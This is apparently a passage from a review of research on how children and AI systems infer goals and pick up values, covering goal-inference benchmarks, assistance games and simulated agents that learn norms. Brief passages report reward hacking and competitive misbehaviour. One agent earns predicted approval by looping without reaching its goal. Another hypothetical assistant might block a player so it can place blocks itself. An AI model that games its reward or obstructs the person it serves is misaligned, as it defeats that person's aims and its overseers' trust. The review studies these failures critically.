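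Differences in helping can also come from a lack of practice. *Cultural variation in the early development of initiative in children's prosocial helping* draws on interviews with 64 Mexican-heritage and European American mothers in the United States. Most two- and three-year-olds in both groups helped voluntarily, but the mothers' reports suggested that the groups diverge as children get older. *Raising Helpful Children*, a review of parenting in white American families, notes that many parents who want helpful children still limit their chances to help. A boy whose parents keep him out of the kitchen may help less at seven even if he never learned a norm against helping.

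Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing groups who live side by side. Lew-Levy and colleagues studied 179 BaYaka and Bandongo children and adults, who each chose between keeping two sweets and giving one to an anonymous person. The researchers expected children to match adults earlier when sharing within their own group than when sharing across groups, but found no sign of this. They conclude that children learn the norms for both kinds of sharing by middle childhood.

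The game is weak evidence for that conclusion. The estimated chance of giving was 42% for the youngest children and between 36% and 45% for adults, depending on the group and the recipient. Because giving changed so little with age, the researchers could not estimate precisely when its development was complete. For Bandongo sharing within their own group, they estimated an age of about 13, with a plausible range of 6 to 20. They also warn that choices about anonymous people may not reflect how villagers share with people they know.

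Lew-Levy and colleagues cite research on Matsigenka children in Peru, who adopted norms from their Mestizo neighbours by spending time with them, mostly at school. The children still lived in Matsigenka families, so growing up with their parents can't explain the change. School itself might, because it brings new routines and rewards as well as new people.

Researchers would have to change what children see or hear, without changing the rest of their lives, to separate the routes. They did this for a few minutes in the experiment with generous and stingy parents, and the effect differed between India and Boston. Nobody has yet done it over the years between the ages of five and 13, when children's behaviour comes to resemble that of the adults around them.

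## Tests of whether machines can infer goals and help

Researchers can choose everything a program sees, which they can't do for a child between the ages of five and 13. But to study how values spread, they first need a program that can work out what a single person is trying to do. Some researchers have tested this ability with tasks adapted from infant experiments, and others by testing whether programs can help someone.

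### Measuring a program's surprise

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts infant experiments to test machines, measuring a program's prediction error instead of looking time. Each test shows the program simple shapes on a grid, seen from above. One shape, the agent, moves around and acts eight times. The test then shows two possible endings, one expected and one unexpected, and the program passes if its largest prediction error is greater for the unexpected one. Guessing would score 50%.

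One item copies Woodward's experiment with the bear and the ball. For example, the agent travels eight times to a blue object on the left and ignores a red one on the right. The objects then swap places. The agent goes right, to the blue object, in the expected ending and left, to the red one, in the unexpected ending. The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier trips, because the agent follows much the same path to the same place. A program that has learned only where the agent goes will therefore rate the expected ending as more surprising.

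The other items test whether a program expects different agents to have different preferences and an agent to settle for its second choice when walls surround its first. They also test whether the program expects an agent to take an efficient route and to fetch a key only when a locked barrier is in the way.

Programs could first train on 28,000 other episodes, all with expected endings. In some, an agent chose between two objects right next to it, and in others, an agent crossed the grid to reach a single object. To pass the item with the swapped objects, a program had to combine what it had learned from both kinds of episode.

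Gandhi and colleagues tested three deep learning systems, which learn patterns from examples with few built-in assumptions about what those patterns mean. On the swapped objects, two of them scored about 48% and tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. The third scored 26%, well below chance, because it had learned that the agent's goal was a particular place.

All three systems did well on efficient routes, but two of them also predicted that an agent would move efficiently when it had taken needless detours from the start. Infants form no expectations about such an agent. The systems had probably learned to find short paths without learning that a path is evidence about the agent taking it.

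The systems had mastered their training tasks but failed to apply what they had learned to new combinations. This result covers only three systems and one set of training videos, so it doesn't show that a machine can't learn to infer goals from examples.

Shu and colleagues developed a similar test, called AGENT, at the same time and checked it against adults' judgments. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites another, a 2024 benchmark by Li, Yasuda and colleagues that covers affiliation and belief as well as intention.

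### Building in goals and planning

A year later, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) got nearly perfect scores in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They used a hierarchical model, the kind that let the traveller judge a fourth villager from the first three. In their model, each agent has lasting preferences, uses them to pick a goal on each trip, and plans a route to it. The softmax formula gives the probability of each step, and the model estimates each agent's preferences and efficiency.

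A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the model starts with no idea how strongly an agent prefers blue to red, and treats every probability of choosing blue as equally likely. If the agent then makes n trips, all to the blue object, the probability that it will choose blue next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight trips to the blue object, the probability that the agent chooses it again is 9/10. A trip to the red object is therefore surprising, wherever the red object is. A new agent has made no earlier trips, so the probability is 1/2 and neither choice is surprising. If walls surround the blue object, the model removes it from the options and predicts that the agent will choose red.

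| What the program should expect | Deep learning systems, 2021 | Bayesian model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent prefers an object, wherever it is | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| Different agents have different preferences | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| An agent may take its second choice if it can't reach its first | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| An agent takes efficient routes, unless it has been inefficient before | 83–89% | 96.0% |
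| An agent fetches a key only when it needs one | 67–80% | 98.5% |

The result shows that a few assumptions about goals and planning are enough to pass these tests. The researchers supplied those assumptions, including the rule about objects the agent can't reach, so the result doesn't show how a machine could learn them. They also told the model where everything was, while the deep learning systems had to work from images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version that extracted this information from 3D scenes did about as well, but acknowledge that such models take more design work as environments and goals become more realistic.

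### How well current models infer goals

Many of today's systems are language models or vision-language models, which learn from images as well as text. Recent tests of these systems use stories and videos about people instead of moving shapes.

One such test, MMToM-QA, has 600 questions about people doing things at home. Some ask what a person believes, such as where she thinks an object is, and others ask what she is trying to get. Each question has two possible answers. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on their own and then with an ordinary program that helped them keep track of events. In the second test, the model translated each story into a list of facts and actions. The program checked that each action was possible and worked out the resulting situation. The model then answered from this record.

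| Model | Beliefs, model alone | Goals, model alone | Goals, with the checked record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.6% | 42.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 51.5% | 89.0% |

Without help, the models did no better than a coin toss on questions about goals. With the record, two of them scored above 82.5% on these questions, which is people's score on the whole test. Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail such tests mainly because they lose track of events, and less because they reason poorly about minds. This may not fully explain the results, because questions about beliefs also require keeping track of events, and Claude answered 93% of those correctly without help.

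The researchers also looked at 40 questions, drawn from this test and a similar one, that GPT-4o still got wrong when given the record. In 27 of them, the record was correct but the model reasoned incorrectly. In one story, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips inside and didn't take them. The model concluded that she was looking for chips. An observer using inverse planning would conclude that she wasn't, because someone who wanted chips would probably have taken them.

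Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, raised GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA to 95%. Their method keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done, and uses each piece of evidence only for the conclusions it can support. In their example, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, but he finds nothing there. If she thought the magazine was there, she was trying to help. If she knew it was on the table, she was probably misleading him. On MuMA-ToM, a test with several characters, the method scored 92.6%, close to the human score of 93.5%.

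Inferring goals from video is harder for models. In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about real videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 57% right, while people averaged 91%. The questions cover how objects move as well as what people intend, so these scores don't measure goal inference alone. Failure to see what was in the videos doesn't fully explain the models' errors. On a sample of 200 questions, six of seven models did much better when the researchers asked only about a visible detail needed for the answer.

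In multiple-choice tests, the model also doesn't have to come up with possible goals itself. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded 348 people wearing smart glasses. The participants followed scripts, so the researchers knew what each person was supposed to want. For example, someone who has just put one item in a recycling bin and has another in front of her might want to know whether that can be recycled too. Given four options, the best model picked the right goal 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to come up with the goal themselves, even the larger ones suggested something relevant only 55% of the time.

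Models with built-in structure still have an advantage on some tasks. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) showed 60 people a hand acting on a stack of blocks and asked which of two structures the person was trying to build. They also asked which first move would lead to a given structure. A model that simulates the person's body and gravity had a correlation of 0.88 with people's answers, a closer match than GPT-5's. Simulating gravity matters because a builder can sometimes lift one block and let the blocks resting on it fall into place.

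These studies mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. Even so, the tested models did far better than the deep learning systems of 2021. Current models can often infer a person's immediate goal about as well as people can when they are given a reliable account of what happened. They are less reliable when they have to work out what happened from video or think of the possible goals themselves.

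Direct comparisons with children are still limited. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. On stories about other people's minds, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models answered more like more able children. But the stories were about beliefs and emotions, so the results don't show whether the models infer goals as children do.

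### From watching to helping

A helper has to act on its guess about what someone wants. In 2021, Xavier Puig and colleagues published Watch-And-Help, a test that takes place in simulated homes. A program watched a simulated person do a household task once, such as setting a table. It then had to help her do the same task in a different home as quickly as possible. The rooms and objects were in different places, so copying her movements would have been little use.

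The program in that test saw a complete demonstration before it had to help. A 2023 version removed the demonstration, so the program had to infer the goal while the person was working towards it. This is much harder because early actions fit many goals, and a program that waits until it is sure may have little left to help with. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) measured how often several trained networks could identify an agent's goal from part of its path. The best network, which had built-in structure for mental states, was right 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 59% after nine tenths.

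### Learning a goal while helping

Assistance games describe this problem mathematically. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In their version, a robot shares a person's reward function but has to learn what that function is. The robot therefore has a reason to accept corrections and to hold back when it is unsure.

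Earlier studies used small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger game, based on Minecraft, in which a player and an assistant build a house out of blocks. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and only the player can see the plan. Both receive +1 when either places or removes a block correctly, and −1 when either gets one wrong.

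If the assistant is right about a block with probability p, its expected reward for placing it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Ignoring later effects, the assistant should place a block only if it is more than 50% sure that the block belongs there. An assistant that knows nothing about the house will nearly always be wrong. This helps explain why a standard reinforcement learning method failed. Its early guesses earned negative rewards, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with extra encouragement, it built only 7% of the house.

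AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions, then chooses an action that leads to a high expected reward. When the player does something unexpected, the predictions change. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others.

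The assistant trained with simulated players, so these had to behave like real people. Players that simply maximised reward were too fast. One finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by combining planning with imitation of recorded games. With the best simulated player, the assistant built 26% of the house and left the player with 179 blocks to place or remove instead of 245.

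An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only 3%. The researchers had recorded only nine games with a human assistant for it to learn from, so it might have done better with more examples.

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

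Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small vision-language models to infer goals as they help, without anyone labelling what the people in the training data wanted. The model watches someone act, suggests several goals, and gives each a probability q. Its reward in training is

Σ q × log(P(actions | goal) × P(goal)) − Σ q × log q

The first sum rewards the model for suggesting plausible goals that would make the person's actions likely. The second keeps it from settling on one goal too soon. For any set of suggested goals, the reward is highest when their probabilities follow Bayes' rule. If P(actions | goal) × P(goal) is 0.3 for setting the table and 0.1 for washing up, the best probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

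Models trained this way did better than the other methods Zhang and colleagues tested, both at answering questions about goals and at helping people reach them. In a study with human users, a small model was also fast enough to help in real time. But the training depends on a planning program or a language model to estimate how likely an action is under each goal, so the model's inferences can only be as good as those estimates.

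Conversational assistants face a similar problem when users leave out part of what they want. *π-Bench* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks that unfold over several exchanges. It found that assistants still struggle to act on needs the user hasn't mentioned, and that this ability is distinct from completing the task. Earlier interactions with the same user helped assistants act on these unstated needs.

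### Serving a goal without adopting it

A machine could do well on all these tests without acquiring any values from the people it observes. An assistant acts on the goal it infers, but only for as long as the person has that goal.

In the Minecraft game, each round begins with a new house. After helping a hundred players build cottages with gardens, the assistant may well expect the next player to want a garden. But if she wants a bare tower, the assistant should help her build one, and it would be worse at helping if it had come to value gardens for their own sake.

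The assistant also has no reason to object to a player's goal. If the plan involved knocking down a neighbour's house, each block correctly removed would earn +1, just like a block correctly placed. A person who had adopted the village's values would hesitate, even if she understood the plan perfectly. To do the same, the assistant would need to know what the villagers value as a group and weigh that against the player's wishes, but the game represents only one person's goal.

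Arguably, the assistant does have one value, helpfulness, since it helps every player with every house. But its designers built that value into the reward, so the assistant didn't learn it by watching helpful people. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead. Such an assistant would still need to work out what the player wanted, but it would use that knowledge to compete with her.

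Researchers could test whether an assistant had adopted anything from the players by leaving it alone in a half-built village and watching what it did. The Minecraft game doesn't allow this test, because building earns no reward unless a player has a plan.

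## Simulated agents that learn from other agents

The Minecraft assistant had to estimate what each player was building before it could help. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner also has to estimate what others are trying to do, which soon takes a lot of computation. People and other animals also learn from each other in ways that take less computation, such as following someone who seems to know where the food is, or avoiding whatever makes the neighbours angry. To find out how much one agent can learn from another without working out its goals, researchers have built simulated agents that learn in these ways.

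A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a result, but not that children or any AI system in use learn that way. The agents in these simulations also learn from scratch, whereas agents built on language models, which can copy one another too, have already been trained on a great deal of human text.

In this research, "value" often means the total reward an agent expects from a situation or an action, such as the points it will probably collect after turning left at a certain square of a maze. An agent can learn these expected rewards perfectly without having values in the ordinary sense, such as generosity.

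### Following an expert to hidden goals

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that can watch another player, remember what it saw and carry on alone. The Google DeepMind team knew of no earlier agent trained by reinforcement learning that had this kind of memory. They had released a first version of the work in 2022 as *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*.

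The agent moved around a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres. It earned a point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost a point for entering a wrong one. Every game had a new order, which the agent couldn't see. It could go round the circuit in either direction, so with n spheres, a random guess at the whole order would be right with probability

2 / (n − 1)!

The chance of guessing the correct order is 1 in 3 with four spheres and 1 in 12 with five. A second player, the expert, knew the order. During training, the expert was a simple program that visited the spheres in that order.

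An agent that trained without an expert learned to stay away from the spheres altogether, presumably because wrong guesses lost it points. Adding an expert was not enough either. The agent also needed:

- A memory. Without one, it scored nothing.
- An expert that came and went during each game. If the expert was always there, the agent learned to follow it but couldn't carry on once it left.
- Attention to the expert. In training, the agent had to predict where the expert was. Without this exercise, it treated the expert as part of the background.
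- Varied worlds that became harder as the agent improved. Agents that met only the hardest worlds from the start hardly learned at all.

To measure how much the agent got from the expert, the researchers compared its scores in three conditions:

transmission = ½ × (F − S) / E + ½ × (H − S) / E

E is the expert's score. S is the agent's score alone, F is its score when the expert stays throughout, and H is its score when the expert leaves halfway. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that can only follow will score 20 when the expert stays and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so its transmission score is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route will score 20 both times, so its transmission score is 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets a transmission score of 0, however well it plays.

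In a small, flat world with four spheres, the transmission score rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, and then towards 1 as it learned to remember what the expert did. The score then fell back towards 0, while the agent went on earning more points. The agent had learned to try visiting the spheres in different orders and keep the one that worked, and it became faster than the expert. Agents trained without an expert didn't discover this strategy. A low transmission score can therefore mean that an agent has already learned all it needs from others.

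Making the worlds gradually harder stopped the agent from becoming independent in this way. The researchers then tested it in new worlds, with recordings of a human player as the expert. The 2022 version reports a final transmission score of 0.85 for empty worlds with four spheres, and lower scores for five. The agent kept scoring well for several stretches of 900 steps after the expert had gone, although its training games had lasted only 1,800 steps each. It also coped with an expert that moved at random up to 30% of the time. When the ground was bumpier and the obstacles denser than in training, the agent could still follow the expert but could no longer remember what it had been shown.

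The agent clearly learned its route from the expert. Both directions around the circuit earned the same points, but in 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

The agent also followed bad experts. When an expert went round in a wrong order and then left, the agent kept to that order even though it lost points. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to the agent having trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggest adding experts that make mistakes or have different goals, so that an agent learns which ones to copy. An observer who understood that the expert was trying to earn points could have noticed that the route wasn't earning any, much as Meltzoff's toddlers realised that the man with the dumbbell had failed to do what he intended.

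The researchers also don't know whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves, which would resemble Woodward's test with the bear and the ball.

Even an agent that passed this test would have learned a skill rather than a value in the everyday sense, because it sought points from the start and the expert showed it how to get them. Bhoopchand and colleagues call this cultural transmission because knowledge passes from one player to another. They leave open whether similar training could produce an agent that copies beliefs, desires and intentions as well as behaviour.

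### When watching brings no benefit

An agent on its own scored almost nothing in the game with the spheres, so it had a lot to gain from an expert. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, used the same measure in a game that an agent can learn to play quite well alone. The game resembles Minecraft. Players find food, fight off zombies, collect wood and stone, and make tools. A player earns a point for each of the 22 achievements it completes.

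The researchers first trained experts, then put them in the game with a newcomer. Some newcomers could see the experts throughout, some only for the first 50 steps of each game, and some not at all. The experts stayed in the game even when the newcomer couldn't see them, so all newcomers could use their tools. The researchers also trained some newcomers to predict what nearby players would do, a method that had helped agents learn from each other in an earlier, simpler game.

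| What the newcomer could see | Achievements, ordinary training | Achievements, with practice at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Experts throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| No experts | 15.44 | not tested |

The experts averaged 15.84 achievements. For ordinary training, the transmission score is ½ × (14.44 − 15.44) / 15.84 + ½ × (14.68 − 15.44) / 15.84, or −0.056 ± 0.083. With the extra practice, the score is −0.010 ± 0.080. Seeing an expert made no clear difference in either case.

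Ye and colleagues think the players were too far apart to learn from each other. Nothing in the game rewards players for staying together, and they tended to move out of each other's sight. When the researchers added a reward for staying close, players followed each other but completed fewer achievements. A player that follows someone else explores less and collects fewer resources. Following may still be worthwhile if the player learns quickly from what it sees, but these players apparently didn't.

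Another possible explanation is that the newcomers had little to gain from watching. Those that couldn't see the experts scored 15.44, almost as high as the experts' 15.84. If watching had made the others as good as the experts, the transmission score would have been only (15.84 − 15.44) / 15.84, or 0.025, which is too small to detect with margins of this size. The result shows that newcomers gained little from watching in this game, but it is weak evidence that they would gain little in a game where the experts knew much more than they did.

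Players did benefit from each other's crafting tables, which they need to make most tools. When four players learned together without any experts, they used tables that another player had built more than 90% of the time, compared with about 75% if they had picked tables at random. A player can use someone else's table without having seen who built it.

### Sharing an expert's values without inferring them

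In the sphere game, the agent needed long training to learn how to learn from an expert. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, instead gave their agents two very simple rules for using an expert and examined what the agents learned as a result.

Each agent searched for rewards in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. Four squares held rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75 points, with some random variation, and the agent lost 1 point for each move that didn't earn points. A round ended when the agent found a reward or had made 40 moves. For the first ten rounds, the agent could see an expert that had already practised in the same maze for 120 rounds. The agent then played ten more rounds alone.

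The agent kept a number, Q(s, a), for every square s and every move a it could make there. This number is the value of the move if the agent then continues as well as it can. After each move, the agent adjusted the number a little towards what had happened. Model-free agents learned only in this way. Model-based agents also learned where each move leads and used this knowledge to rehearse moves without making them.

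The first rule, decision biasing, pulls the agent towards the expert:

P(move) = (1 − ω) × P(move, if alone) + ω × (1 if the move brings the agent closest to the expert, otherwise 0)

The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull towards the expert. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of four moves is best and would pick each with probability 0.25. If ω is 0.8, it moves towards the expert with probability 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 = 0.85.

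The second rule, value shaping, changes what the agent expects. Whenever the expert makes a move a on a square s, the agent adds a bonus κ to its own value for that move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ

The agent then chooses with the softmax formula, so it becomes more likely to make the expert's move if it reaches that square. With β at 1 and all four moves valued at 1, a bonus of 2 would raise the chance of the expert's move from 25% to 71%. Neither rule refers to what the expert wants or believes.

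Keßler and colleagues ran three experiments of 1,000 simulations each, with the parts of the maze rearranged at random. In the first experiment, the expert left after the tenth round and nothing else changed.

| How the agent used the expert | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Did much worse than the model-based agent | Did best of the agents without an expert |
| Moved towards it | Did well, then collapsed when the expert left | Did well, and did best of all after the expert left |
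| Raised the value of its moves | Matched the expert, and stayed at that level | Matched the expert, and stayed at that level |

The researchers then compared each agent's values with the expert's. Agents that had never seen the expert developed somewhat similar values because they had explored the same maze. Agents that had used the expert developed values closer to the expert's, particularly near the rewards, except for the one that collapsed. Model-based agents that had used the expert also learned a model of where moves lead that was closer to the expert's.

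The agents came to share the expert's values because the rules took them to the places the expert went, where they found the same rewards and adjusted their values accordingly. The model-based agents could then apply what they had learned to other squares by rehearsing. An agent with no idea of the expert's goals could therefore end up valuing nearly the same things because it had nearly the same experiences.

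The model-free agent that moved towards the expert failed because it had stayed too close to the expert's path and learned little about the rest of the maze. When the expert left, the agent couldn't use rehearsal to fill the gaps, and it did worse than a model-free agent that had always been alone. The researchers may have made this failure worse by choosing the strength of the pull that gave the best results in the first ten rounds. The expert was always there in those rounds, so an agent wasn't penalised for relying on it too much.

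In the second experiment, two of the rewards swapped places when the expert left. Nearly all the agents did worse at first, including those whose bonuses now favoured the wrong moves, but every model-based agent recovered. In the third experiment, agents started each round from slightly different squares. Most agents that had used the expert did a little worse for a short time, then recovered. The same model-free agent's performance collapsed in both experiments.

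Keßler and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why humans copy useless steps more than chimpanzees do. Copying actions is risky for a learner that can't plan, but one that can plan can make sense of its experiences later. This explanation is speculative, since there has been little research on how chimpanzees plan, and the simulations included neither species.

These simulations show that agents can come to share an expert's values without inferring its goals, at least when they and the expert find the same things rewarding. If the expert had headed for a square that gave the agent no reward, the agent would still have followed it there. A bonus might have kept the agent coming back for a while after the expert left, but each visit would have lowered the value of going there. Neither rule can make an agent care about something it doesn't already find rewarding.

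Keßler and colleagues didn't include an agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning, so their simulations can't show how much better or worse goal inference would have done with its extra computation. They say that only experiments with people can show whether people learn this way.

### Keeping a caregiver's approval

An agent in a maze can check the expert's choices against the rewards it finds. But a girl who gives away nine sweets is left with fewer sweets. For her to find giving rewarding, the reward has to come from somewhere else, such as her mother's approval, and her mother won't always be there to give it.

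*Value Internalization*, by Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner, presents a simulation of this problem. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. When the agent reaches the green square, a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4. If the square is five steps away, the total reward for the trip is 0.4 − 5 × 0.045, or 0.175, with the caregiver there. Without the caregiver, the total is −0.225, so the agent would do better to stay where it is.

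An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to reach the green square while the caregiver was there, but when the caregiver left after 6,000 training episodes, the agent's performance quickly fell to zero.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent a second neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's approval. The agent's utility was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's approval and Rᵢ is the approval the network predicts. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. After the caregiver left, the agent therefore rewarded itself for actions it predicted she would have approved of. It kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

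The predicted approval also let agents keep learning after the caregiver had left. In one test, agents trained with a single obstacle and then moved, without the caregiver, to grids with five. Those that could learn from predicted approval did better than those that kept their old policy fixed, and their performance did not differ reliably from that of agents that still had a caregiver. The network's knowledge may carry over to new situations more easily than a policy does, because the network only has to recognise what the caregiver would approve of, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right.

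But the network's predictions have to be accurate. Each time the researchers doubled the network's approval data, its error fell about tenfold. When they trained the network on only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent found ways to earn predicted approval without doing what the caregiver wanted. In one case it went in loops and never reached the green square. Its predicted approval rose while it reached the square less often.

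The researchers suggest that a learner is ready to leave its caregiver when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

where n is the amount of approval it has received, B is the benefit of having good predictions and C is the cost of the caregiver's attention. In words, the caregiver should stop when one more piece of feedback would help the learner less than it costs to provide.

In the last simulation, another agent wanted to reach a green square, but a boulder blocked its way. The learner could pick up the boulder and move it, and the caregiver gave the learner approval when the other agent reached the square. After the caregiver left, ordinary agents stopped helping. Agents that had learned to predict her approval kept moving boulders out of the way in layouts they hadn't seen before.

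This comes closer to adopting a value than anything the agents in the maze did. The learner helped without an audience or any outside reward, even though helping carried a small penalty. However, the researchers built the learner to seek approval and to count predicted approval as reward. They also didn't increase the penalty to see when it would stop helping.

It is also unclear what the learner came to value. The other agent always wanted the green square, so the learner may have valued seeing that agent on the square, whether or not the agent wanted to be there. In a related example from the researchers, if the caregiver had approved as soon as the boulder moved, the learner would have concluded that moving boulders was the goal. A more sophisticated learner would have to work out whether the caregiver approves of something for its own sake or for what it leads to, so it would need goal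 inference after all, but about the caregiver.

The paper compares this process to how developers train language models on human ratings, where the raters act a little like caregivers.

### Learning to enforce a rule

Children also learn from disapproval, much of it from people other than their caregivers. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) simulates a group in which any agent can punish any other.

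Twelve agents learned in a shared world full of berries, with eight agents in it at a time. Each berry was worth 4 points, but pink ones were poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a pink berry, every berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for agents to work out which berry had made them ill.

In one version of the world, eating pink berries was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, though only the others could see it. Any agent could punish another by hitting it with a beam, which took 35 points from the victim. The punisher gained 15 points if the victim had broken the taboo and lost 20 if it hadn't. An agent can learn much more easily from losing 35 points straight after eating a pink berry than from getting less from berries 100 steps later.

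Agents avoided the poison better with the taboo than without it, and they earned more points overall even though each punishment reduced the group's total by at least 20. They started with no concept of a rule or a punishment. They first had to learn to punish agents that had changed colour, and the others could learn to avoid pink berries only once enough agents were doing this.

In a third version, a harmless berry was also taboo. The researchers call this a "silly rule" because it only stops agents from eating good food. Yet agents earned more with both taboos than with the sensible one alone. Spotting and punishing an offender takes the same skill for every taboo, so the silly rule gave agents more practice. Better enforcement made it easier to learn which berries to avoid. An earlier paper on the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports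 this benefit in the middle stages of learning.

A family that taps its glasses before drinking might benefit in the same way if being corrected about glasses teaches its children how to correct each other about hitting. The simulation suggests this is possible in principle, but its agents didn't have to work out from others' behaviour what counted as an offence, which is a difficult part of the children's task. The researchers decided which berries were taboo, made offenders change colour and rewarded agents for punishing them.

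### Working out what a group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to work out which acts were wrong without being told. No act was wrong at the start, and an act became wrong only if agents regularly punished it.

Sixteen agents grew berries of three colours. The more berries of one colour there were, the faster that colour grew, so everyone would do best if they all planted the same one. But half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. Each agent also had an incentive to eat berries and leave the planting to others. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so others could usually recognise a free-rider. Agents could zap each other with a beam. A first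 hit froze the victim for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from it.

Each agent had a neural network that predicted whether the group would punish what another agent was doing. The network learned from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, whether or not it did. If an agent held back, this counted as approval. The researchers then gave each agent an extra reward for punishing in line with the group:

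- +α for zapping another agent when the network put the chance of punishment at 50% or more
- −β for zapping another agent when the network put it below 50%
- 0 for not zapping anyone

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so punishing someone the group approved of cost more than punishing an offender earned.

With this mechanism, small chance differences grew into norms. If agents happened to zap those planting green slightly more often early on, the networks learned to predict this, agents earned extra reward for joining in, and those planting green were zapped even more. Over 20 runs, one colour came to make up more than half the berries on average, and the agents earned more reward than agents without the networks, even after subtracting the reward lost to being zapped. Ten runs of a second game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave similar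 results. The total amount of zapping stayed about the same in the first game and rose in the second, so the agents must have gained from a change in whom they punished.

Some groups settled on planting blue berries, although no agent liked blue best. An early habit of planting blue and punishing free-riders was enough to start the norm, and agents who then planted red or green risked punishment. A newcomer who inferred from the planting that the group's members liked blue best would be wrong about all of them.

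Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the pollution game with agents that learned only from the punishments they witnessed. These agents did better as a group than agents without the networks, but not as well as those with the public record. In a village, gossip may provide something like that record.

The networks also had to stop learning after a certain point. When they went on learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. The cause is uncertain. One possibility is that once everyone obeyed a norm, there were no offenders left to punish, so the networks forgot how to recognise an offence and the old behaviour came back. But an agent whose network has stopped learning can't recognise a new norm when the group's norms change.

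Agents can use this mechanism to learn only norms whose violations are visible at a glance. The researchers compare the coloured agents to a child with chocolate all over her face, whom an adult can scold without having seen her take the biscuit. Agents couldn't learn a norm against breaking promises this way, because a broken promise leaves no visible mark on the person who broke it.

These agents didn't adopt the norms the way the agent with the boulder arguably adopted helping. They had a built-in motivation to punish what the group punished, but they obeyed only to avoid being zapped. In Kelly's terms, they resemble the driver who keeps to the speed limit for fear of a fine. The researchers could have tested this by switching off the beams and watching what the agents planted.

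In later work, *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* assumes that everyone automatically follows the same scheme of punishment, in order to study how the right norm can lead agents to take on different jobs. The agents don't learn whom to punish, which is the step that Vinitsky and colleagues simulated.

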